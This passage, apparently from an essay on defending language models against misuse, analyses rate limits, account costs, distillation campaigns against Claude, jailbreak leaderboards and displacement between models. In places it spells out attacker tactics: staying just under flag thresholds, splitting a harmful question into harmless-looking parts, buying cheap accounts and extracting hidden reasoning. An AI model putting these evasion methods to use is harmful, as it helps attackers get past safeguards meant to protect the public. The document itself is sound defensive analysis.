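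Separate figures for different kinds of request would be better still. Hughes and colleagues found that requests which were hard to get past one model tended to be hard to get past most others too, so the requests that succeed within a cap are not a random sample. If fifty tries are enough for insults and misinformation but not for weapons, the average understates the cap's value, but if weapons requests are among the easy ones, the average could overstate it.

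## Velocity counters and the price of new accounts

Any per-account limit gets weaker as new identities become easier to obtain. If a hundred accounts cost only a few dollars, a cap of fifty tries on each hardly matters. A provider can make identities scarcer by changing what it counts and what it checks.

### How a counter works

Velocity counters come from payment fraud prevention. Someone with a list of stolen card numbers often tests them with small purchases to find out which still work. No single purchase looks suspicious, but a shop that counts attempts can notice that one computer has tried twenty cards in an hour.

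A language-model provider that builds a similar counter has to choose which event to count, the time window, the threshold and the action to take when the count reaches it. It also has to choose how quickly old events stop mattering, which is called decay.

In the simplest version, each flag counts in full for 30 days and then expires. If the provider suspends accounts at 20 flags, an attacker who knows the rule can stop at 19, wait for the flags to expire, and start again. This allows about 230 flagged tries a year from one account.

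Flags can also fade gradually. Suppose each one loses half its weight every seven days, and the provider suspends an account when the total reaches 20. An attacker who raises one flag a day levels off at

1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/7)) ≈ 10.6,

and never loses the account. An attacker who raises two a day loses it on day 29. Slower decay would catch more patient attackers, but it would also hold an honest user's old false alarms against them for longer.

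A fixed threshold works badly when customers differ greatly in size. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month gets about one false flag and has practically no chance of reaching a threshold of twenty. A business that sends 4,000 requests a minute would reach it in five minutes. The provider could instead suspend customers who have more than 1% of their requests flagged. But an attacker could then raise twenty flags without being suspended by sending about 2,000 requests in total, most of them harmless, which would cost $20 at one cent per request.

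### What else to count

Providers can also count events by payment card, phone number, device or network address. Suppose an attacker's 1,000 accounts share 50 cards. A daily limit of 50 requests per account allows 50,000 requests a day, while the same limit per card allows 2,500.

Honest users also share networks and payment cards. Thousands of students may use one university network, and a company may pay for all its employees with one card. A limit low enough to stop an attacker with fifty cards would probably also stop the company, unless it had asked for an exemption.

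Links like these helped Anthropic identify the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, in which Chinese AI developers trained their own models on Claude's answers. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Attackers can avoid such links by paying for separate cards and connections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign in which Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Alibaba also routed their traffic through home internet connections, which made the accounts harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers.

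Similar prompts can link accounts even if nothing else does. Anthropic saw variations of an innocent-looking request for careful data analysis arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In image recognition, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed closing accounts that sent too many similar pictures, and other researchers then built more defenses of that kind. But Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, defeated them with attacks that adjusted to what each defense rejected.

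### What a new account costs

Many websites ask new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied businesses that hired people to solve these puzzles for customers, who could pay as little as $1 per thousand.

Complete accounts were also cheap. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, at a median price of about four cents. Using their findings, Twitter disabled most of the several million accounts the researchers had traced to these merchants. For a short time, most newly bought accounts arrived already suspended, but the merchants began to recover within weeks.

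Checking phone numbers raises the price of a new account by an amount that depends on the country. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in 2025, tracks the price of having someone else receive a website's verification text. In the year to July 2025, the average price was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK and 26 cents in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

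The table applies some of these prices to the attacker from earlier sections, who pays one cent per try, succeeds on 2% of tries and can make fifty tries per account, so each success takes one account on average.

| What the attacker buys for each account | Price | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| A CAPTCHA solution (2010) | $0.001 | $0.50 |
| A Twitter account (2013) | $0.04 | $0.54 |
| A US phone verification (2025) | $0.26 | $0.76 |
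| A Japanese phone verification (2025) | $4.93 | $5.43 |

Only the Japanese phone check makes much difference. An attacker can avoid even that by using a number from another country, so the check adds only the price of a number from the cheapest country the provider accepts. Excluding cheap countries would raise that price but also shut out their honest residents.

An account for a leading language model probably costs more than any of these, since it may require a phone number, a payment card and a connection from a permitted country. The added cost per request also depends on how many requests the account makes before the provider closes it. A $5 account adds ten cents to each request if the provider closes it after 50 requests, but a twentieth of a cent if it lasts for 10,000.

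Attackers can also steal an account instead of opening one. Anthropic describes a case in which a criminal stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter checks on new accounts would not have helped, because the key came from a real customer. A counter that compared each customer's activity with that customer's past activity might have helped, if the thief's use looked different enough.

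### Making extra identities less useful

A provider can give new identities very little access instead of making them expensive. Web advertising has a similar problem. Under a proposed standard, websites can request statistics about which adverts led to purchases, and each request uses part of a privacy allowance on the user's device. Someone who registers many web domains could exhaust the allowance and prevent honest sites from measuring anything.

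*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each site a quota and limits how many sites' quotas a single user action can activate, so that the damage an attacker can do grows with the number of real user actions rather than the number of domains. The standard's draft now includes this method.

A language-model provider could tie its limits to a history of paid use, which is harder to produce in bulk than an email address. Suppose a new account gets five requests a day for its first month and fifty after that. An attacker who loses each account within a day would need ten times as many accounts to make the same number of requests as under a flat limit of fifty. Honest new users would face the low limit too, and the policy would make old accounts more attractive to thieves.

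### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to distill Claude without permission and does not sell access to it in China. The distillation campaigns against Claude show how account controls fare against a large company that needs millions of answers.

The three campaigns in the February disclosure differed greatly in size. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. By September, Anthropic had found further attacks by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba and 23 million from the same period to Moonshot, as well as 12.1 million over 14 days to DeepSeek.

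The September report also gives the number of accounts used in parts of some campaigns, so we can estimate the effect of a limit of fifty requests per account per day. The last column shows the fewest accounts that could have sent the same traffic under that limit.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts used | Daily exchanges per account | Accounts needed at fifty a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 | 60,000 |
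| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 | 1,540 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 | 400 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 | 600 |

Under the limit, Alibaba would have needed about 17 times as many accounts and Zhipu nearly six times as many. Xiaomi and Moonshot already had more than enough. These averages may understate how heavily the accounts were used, because the labs mostly gained access through resellers whose accounts could also carry other customers' requests.

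At a dollar each, 60,000 accounts would cost Alibaba far less than training a model. Finding that many might still be difficult, and Anthropic would have more chances to notice such a large network. But a limit loose enough for business customers would have hindered Alibaba much less.

In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. They do not break these totals down by account. Some of the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person normally would.

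China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Nearly all the public numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

### What bans achieved

Bans alone did not stop the largest campaign. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The agencies also describe software that automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one.

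It was also hard to tell how large the campaign was. Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). The total in the September report, for May to July, is more than five times as high. Either the campaign grew very quickly or Anthropic later traced traffic to Alibaba that it had not recognised before. In the second case, any counter for the whole campaign would have greatly undercounted the exchanges.

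Faster bans could raise attackers' costs by forcing them to use more accounts. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account that lasted two hours would carry about 70 exchanges, so 151 million exchanges would take more than two million accounts. 许 (2026) says in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation by October, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

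Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Much of the new defense controls access to the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which interests distillers most, so it would be wrong to credit the reduction mainly to limits and bans. Claude gives users a summary of this reasoning, and a classifier blocks attempts to extract the original. New accounts also cannot change earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning.

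Anthropic added two structural controls. It reportedly sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has again charged for requests that certain safeguards block. One lab had tested over 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones in a larger attack. At one cent per request, the failures would have cost the lab about $120. If accounts were suspended after twenty flags and nearly every failure raised a flag, the lab could have lost 600 accounts.

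Even a large reduction may leave a distiller with enough data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, 15 million would remain, almost as many as in all three February campaigns together. Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the attacker can do with each request. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) count quotas, rate limits and bans among the things that determine an attacker's "query budget", the total number of requests they can make, which is separate from the number of different prompts they have. A distiller with more requests than prompts can ask the same question again when an answer is poor. Some defenses alter a model's answers to make them worse training material, and a tight limit on requests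 could make these defenses more effective by leaving fewer chances to try again. However, attackers can also improve the answers on their own computers. In a test of one such defense, deleting repetitive passages made the answers significantly better for training without any extra requests.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Distillation produces a lot of traffic, but an attacker who needs help with one harmful task may be able to split it into a few harmless-looking questions, without raising the number of requests or flags. In job-application fraud, for example, someone trying to get hired under a false identity can ask for help writing a cover letter and preparing for an interview, which are both ordinary requests.

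Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps. They wrote multiple-choice questions that well-defended models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. In their attack, a small open model with few safeguards splits a question into parts, sends them to a stronger model, and uses the replies to choose an answer. The table shows the share of fifty biology questions answered correctly, with at most 12 requests to the stronger model per question.

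| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the question helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly all the direct requests and resisted the jailbreaks best. But the increase from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the benefit, because an attacker could also guess. If guessing gives 25%, the stronger model added about 26 percentage points. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a multiple-choice question is much easier to divide than most real projects.

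A limit on requests is a weak defense against this attack. Under a cap of 50 requests, one account could still ask roughly four questions at 12 requests each. Accuracy rose with the number of parts, so a stricter cap would make the attack somewhat less effective, but it would also stop most ordinary users.

Classifiers that looked at one request at a time also did poorly. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. An existing classifier scored 71% on jailbreaks but only 60% on the parts of divided questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 89% and 76%.

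They then tried defenses that remember what each user has asked before. The simplest checked a user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It worked well when half of the requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker also sent many harmless ones, because the harmful ones were no longer among the recent requests it checked.

A better version keeps up to thirty of each user's most suspicious requests, regardless of age, and has a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 71% for single requests to 86% for users. With the smaller, specially trained classifier, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the gain depends on a judge that can work out how the requests are related. The method is like a velocity counter without decay, except that it also uses the relationships between events. Attackers who mixed in enough harmless requests could still cause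 many more false alarms.

The defense also assumes that each user sends all their requests from one identifiable account. An attacker who spread 12 requests over 12 accounts would leave only one request in each account's history. At the US phone price, that would cost about $3 per question. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues later built their cross-account monitor to detect attacks spread this way. Both defenses require the provider to store users' requests, which some business customers pay or negotiate to avoid.

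### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate counter can be wrong most of the time if attackers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million users, 100 of whom are attackers. The counter catches 90 of the attackers and wrongly trips for only 0.1% of honest users. That is still 10,000 honest people, so the share of alarms that are right is

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

For half its alarms to be correct while it still catches the same 90 attackers, the counter could flag only about one honest user in 110,000. If it flagged a random 0.1% of honest users each month, it would flag nearly 120,000 of them at least once in a year.

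The same counter is much more reliable against a large network of fake accounts. If 24,000 of the ten million accounts belonged to distillers and the counter caught 90% of them, about 68% of the accounts it flagged would be distillers' accounts. A provider could reasonably ban flagged accounts automatically in that case, but not in the first.

Human review would help with the rare attackers. Suppose reviewers clear 99% of the honest users and confirm 90% of the attackers. They would confirm 81 attackers and wrongly flag 100 honest users, so 45% of the users they flag would be attackers. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 10,090 cases would take one person about 210 eight-hour days.

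It matters which error rate a provider reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifiers could block fewer than 0.1% of benign requests. This doesn't show what share of the blocked requests were benign. The number of bans doesn't measure accuracy either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months. If 1% of the later bans were mistakes, 114,000 accounts were closed wrongly.

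### Responses short of a ban

When most alarms are false, the provider needs a response that causes honest users little trouble. It could slow the account down, lower its limit for a day, or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic, for example, can ask users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

Suppose that losing an account costs an honest user the equivalent of $100, and an identity check costs $2 in time and annoyance. In the example with 100 attackers, banning everyone who trips the counter would cost honest users a million dollars, or about $11,000 for each attacker caught. Checking the identity of everyone who trips it would cost honest users $20,000, or about $220 per attacker. Some attackers would pass the check, but they would have to pay for a stolen or borrowed identity.

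A provider can start with the mildest response and become stricter if the suspicious requests continue. Most honest users who trip the counter by chance will not trip it again soon, but people whose work regularly resembles misuse, such as security researchers, may set off every stage.

Some defenses work better if the user doesn't know about them. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. A distiller who gets an error message will open another account, whereas one who gets slightly worse answers may continue for weeks. But the agencies also report that the companies doing the distilling test the quality of what they collect to detect such measures.

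Secrecy is hard on people who are wrongly suspected, because they can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to Claude Fable 5. If a provider secretly gave worse answers to everyone who tripped the counter in the example with 100 attackers, more than 99% of those affected would be honest.

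### Access for verified researchers

Biologists and security researchers have good reasons to send requests that look dangerous, so a provider could verify who they are and give them looser limits. Suppose they account for 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. Moving them to a separate programme would leave 4,000, and the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.9% to 2.2%. Nearly all the remaining alarms would still be false, but the people most likely to be wrongly flagged could avoid them.

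Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In one case, a researcher used Claude to design molecules based on animal venoms, saying the aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. The same work could have produced harmful toxins. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed it because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge an expert's intentions. Anthropic learned that the work was part of a state-supported programme from what the researcher told Claude. It banned the account for evading its regional restrictions.

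An identity check might have revealed the researcher's employer at the start. It would not have settled whether the work was dangerous, since the medical purpose may have been genuine. Someone at the provider would still have to decide which institutions and projects to trust.

Special access also gives attackers a reason to fake eligibility. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Trusted access therefore needs stricter checks than an ordinary account. These checks will be easiest to pass for researchers at large, well-known institutions and hardest for independent researchers, even if their work is just as legitimate.

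## Whether blocked attackers move to other models

Someone who runs out of accounts with one provider can sign up with another. The effect of a provider's limits on misuse overall therefore depends on how many of the people it stops go on to try another model, and how often they succeed there. If the limits stop *b* attackers, a share *m* of them move, and a share *q* of those get what they wanted elsewhere, the number of attacks prevented is

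*b*(1 − *mq*).

Suppose the limits stop 90 attackers. If half of them move to other models and 80% of those succeed, the limits prevent 54 attacks. If all of them move and the success rate is the same, the limits prevent only 18.

FAR.AI's launch post for its tests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), assumes that *m* is high. It argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole group depends on the weakest model. FAR.AI did not study how attackers behave, but its tests give some idea of *q* because they compare how easily the same attacks break different models.

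### The price of breaking each model

Timm and colleagues tested four leading models on requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more by hand. The table shows how many attacks reached the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak in at least one domain.

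| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. It is lower than the $102 to $206 quoted earlier for Grok 4.5, which is what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay. That attacker gains little from finding ten versions of the same idea, and has to run extra tests to confirm that the method is reliable. The difference is largest for hacking, where the launch post gives an average of $24 but the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. Many of the hacking jailbreaks were probably very similar to each other.

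An expert who moved to one of the two weaker models would usually need to try only one or two candidates, because about 77% of the hand-built attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Biology was an exception, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. The launch post is therefore wrong to describe $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain. Both weaker models seem to have stronger filters for biology than for hacking. Their providers' systems blocked 81% to 100% of plain biology requests before the model began to answer, but none of the hacking requests.

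The test may still exaggerate how secure the weaker models are in biology. The automated judges missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people had checked. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all the biology requests would score only 67%, below the bar. The misses were probably spread unevenly across attacks, because ten of the expert's attacks reached the bar in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version. Missed successes are less likely to explain the results of Claude and GPT, because people checked 200 answers from earlier versions of those two models and found no successful jailbreaks.

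### What "at least $14,200" means

With no jailbreaks to count, Timm and colleagues could not calculate an average cost for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated how common universal jailbreaks could be without any turning up in the search. If a share *p* of all random combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 of them would all fail is

(1 − *p*)^1,000 ≈ *e*^(−1,000*p*),

which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000. So with 95% confidence, no more than about one combination in 333 is universal, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying this by the attempts per combination and the price per attempt gives a lower bound on the cost.

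This bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers would succeed for less. If one combination in 333 worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one that worked.

The dollar bound is also less precise than it looks, and is better read as "thousands of dollars" than as an exact price. It is $14,200 for each of the twelve pairs of model and domain in which no universal jailbreak was found, even though the models' prices differ. It is also the same whether or not the attacker screens the candidates first, although by the formula Timm and colleagues give, skipping the screen should cost up to 13 times as much when nearly every candidate fails.

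More importantly, it applies only to fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but would have been too expensive to run at that scale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible. GPT-5.5 passed it with no universal jailbreaks found, but the UK AI Security Institute found one within six hours.

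The ranking can also change with each release. None of the ten biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. Scores for the same model can also vary widely. F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in July 2026, while F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* put it at 70.28 a month later. An attacker looking for the weakest model could not rely on either score and would probably do better to try the models directly.

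### When only one provider improves

If the average cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 rose from $58 to $10,000, an attacker willing to use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead would pay $278, only $220 more than before. The cheapest-route argument therefore applies to the choice between companies as well as the choice between methods.

The next table repeats the calculation with the estimates for an attacker who needs one jailbreak. The last column assumes that xAI made Grok as hard to break as the two strongest models and that Google changed nothing.

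| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Added cost if only Grok improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $205 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | $257 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $152 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 | $375 |

If Google then made the same improvement, the attacker's cost would rise by at least another $13,600 in each of these domains. Google's improvement would appear to achieve far more than the first company's, but only because the first company had already improved its safeguards. A company that judged its safeguards solely by their effect on the cheapest attack would have little reason to be the first to improve them.

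These figures are based on the assumption that the four models are interchangeable, which makes safeguards at a single company look less useful than they are. The figures also leave out all other models, which makes the combined effect of several companies' safeguards look greater than it is.

### Would another model do?

For general work, the leading models are fairly close substitutes. In July, F5 Labs found that the latest flagship models ranged from roughly 38% to 53% in average performance, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93. An attacker who chose a less secure model would not necessarily lose much capability.

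However, models with similar average performance may differ greatly in the skills that matter most for a particular attack. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so the $278 might buy a convincing plan that would fail in practice. If one company's model is clearly better than the rest at a dangerous task, blocking access to it prevents more harm, because attackers who move to other models are less likely to succeed.

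Open-weight models are harder to protect with structural controls. Anyone can download one and run it without an account, so no provider can cap its prompts, count its refusals or suspend its user. The user can also alter the model to weaken its safety training. An attacker without suitable hardware could use a company that hosts the model. That company might set its own limits, but the attacker could look for another host.

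The design of FAR.AI's test suggests how much open-weight models can already do. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone can download, to write many of the harmful requests. They then had it answer each request ten times, discarded the answers that did not comply, and used the rest to decide what a harmful answer should contain. They judged whether Claude and GPT had given dangerous help partly by comparing their answers with DeepSeek's. Experts reviewed half of the requests, but this does not establish that DeepSeek's answers were accurate.

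An open-weight model limits how much all the other providers together can raise the cost of an attack. If an attacker could set up an open-weight model that is good enough for the job for $500, the attack would cost no more than $500, even if every hosted model cost $10,000 to break.

### Cases of people changing models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seemed to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

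The operators may have used another model, written the plan themselves, or both. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the campaign probably ran on Chinese models on the operators' own computers. OpenAI mentions locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models in describing the user's wider programme, which employed hundreds of people. An account that used the campaign's hashtag also posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. Few people saw the campaign, and the most popular image OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. There is no reason to think the refusal caused this, since social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

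The best evidence of deliberate switching comes from Antonia Juelich's study of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich interviewed 27 former members, who said the group had used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Special units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several services. Trained users switched accounts when a provider blocked one or when using it became risky. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that when one model refused a request, members tried others.

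Former members may misremember or exaggerate what happened, and most of the use they described dates from 2024. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would work against current safeguards. The group also had help from outside trainers, who supplied laptops and accounts, so it is a poor guide to what a person acting alone would do.

In other cases, people use several models because each is good at something different. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a group probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that other users asked ChatGPT to help them develop an automated phishing system to run on DeepSeek. These people may not have moved because of a limit or a refusal, but they already knew how to use a second model, so a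 ban from the first would probably not have delayed them much. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that also ran on models installed on the operator's premises. Banning the operator's Claude account did not affect it.

None of this gives a value for *m*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, so it may miss sophisticated attackers who go elsewhere. People who give up after a refusal are just as hard to see. OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign only because the user came back.

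### What crime research found

Criminologists have studied this question for longer. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the review of 102 evaluations discussed earlier, found displacement in 26% of observations and a spread of benefits in 27%. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) looked at larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further, and found no significant displacement overall.

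The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement. A project that drove away a few burglars would therefore count the same as one that drove away most of them, so the 26% is not an estimate of *m*. About half of the more than 200 evaluations in the Center's collection had not looked for displacement or a spread of benefits.

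A closer comparison for language models is the market for "booters", websites that flood a chosen server or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters charge a few dollars a month and let people with little skill launch attacks they could not launch by themselves. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when police in several countries began to close these sites.

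On 14 December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. Twenty-three never came back. The other 25 returned at new addresses after a median of 19 hours but attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. The following May, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2018 operation against 15 sites had also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

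The fall in attacks in December 2022 may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas. It is also unclear how many customers moved to other booters. The seized sites led to a page that logged 653,107 network addresses, about a quarter of which were used to visit more than one seized site. Some of the people who tried only one may have given up, but others may have gone straight to a booter that was still open, where the researchers could not see them.

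Two booters that reported over half of all attacks survived both rounds of seizures. They did not grow faster than before, so customers of the closed sites apparently did not move to them in large numbers. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller booters that set up afterwards. Their customers may have come from the closed sites or may never have used a booter before.

From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using one was illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

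### What applies to language models

Blocked users of language models probably move to another model more often than blocked burglars move to another neighbourhood. Burglars need time to get to know a new area, but someone whose prompt fails on one model can paste it into another in less than a minute, and a programmer may only need to change an address and an access key. The main alternative models are also well known.

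The police operations against booters are a better guide, but a single provider would probably achieve less than the police did. The police closed half the market in a day, while a provider that tightens its limits leaves every competitor's models available. Booter customers also had reason to fear arrest, unlike most people who hit a rate limit or lose an account. A warning that mentions the law might still discourage some of these people from trying again with any provider.

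Language models are in one respect harder to replace than booters, because a weaker model may give worse help, while floods of traffic are much alike. Movement to other models is therefore likely to matter most for simple tasks that many models can do well, such as writing fraudulent messages. For a long and difficult project, the attacker may have to choose between using a weaker model and spending more time getting past a stronger one's safeguards.

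### Raising the cost everywhere

If attackers choose the weakest model, strengthening the defenses of that model helps more than strengthening those of the best one. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,200 to $50,000 would not affect an attacker who can break Grok 4.5 for $102, but a minimum cost of $10,000 across all models would.

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum of this kind, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It lists common jailbreak techniques, and no known or easily found combination of them should reliably produce help with weapons or hacking. Companies can meet the standard with defenses their competitors already use, such as separate filters for prompts and answers. According to the launch post, governments could require it when they buy AI services. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets the standard is not necessarily secure.

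The standard and its recommendations cover content safeguards, so a company could follow them and still allow unlimited attempts. A similar standard for structural controls might require every provider to count blocked weapons requests and suspend accounts above some threshold. Attackers would then have fewer places to search for a jailbreak without losing accounts. The threshold would have to depend on the customer's size.

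Providers could also tell each other about attackers. OpenAI says it bans accounts that break its rules and shares information where appropriate. In one case, it confirmed that a group it had banned was the one Anthropic had described in a report. If companies compared payment cards or phone numbers, they could recognize a person who had been flagged on another service, much as a cross-account monitor links accounts within one service.

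Mistakes would spread in the same way. If every provider banned everyone flagged by the counter in the earlier example, 10,000 honest users would lose access to all the main models at once. Sharing only the cases that human reviewers had confirmed would reduce the number to 100, but those users would still need a way to appeal. Providers could instead treat another company's ban as a reason to look more closely at an account.

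Neither approach covers models that people run on their own computers. A developer cannot add a rate limit to a copy someone has already downloaded, and a standard for future releases would bind only developers who accept it or whose governments enforce it. Common standards may still delay attackers' access to the newest capabilities until an open-weight model matches them.

Limits on distillation might lengthen that delay. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that their capabilities spread beyond any government's control if the developers release them openly. Anthropic has an interest here too, but if it is right, a limit that slows distillation also makes other models less useful to attackers blocked elsewhere. It would not help with tasks that open-weight models already do well.
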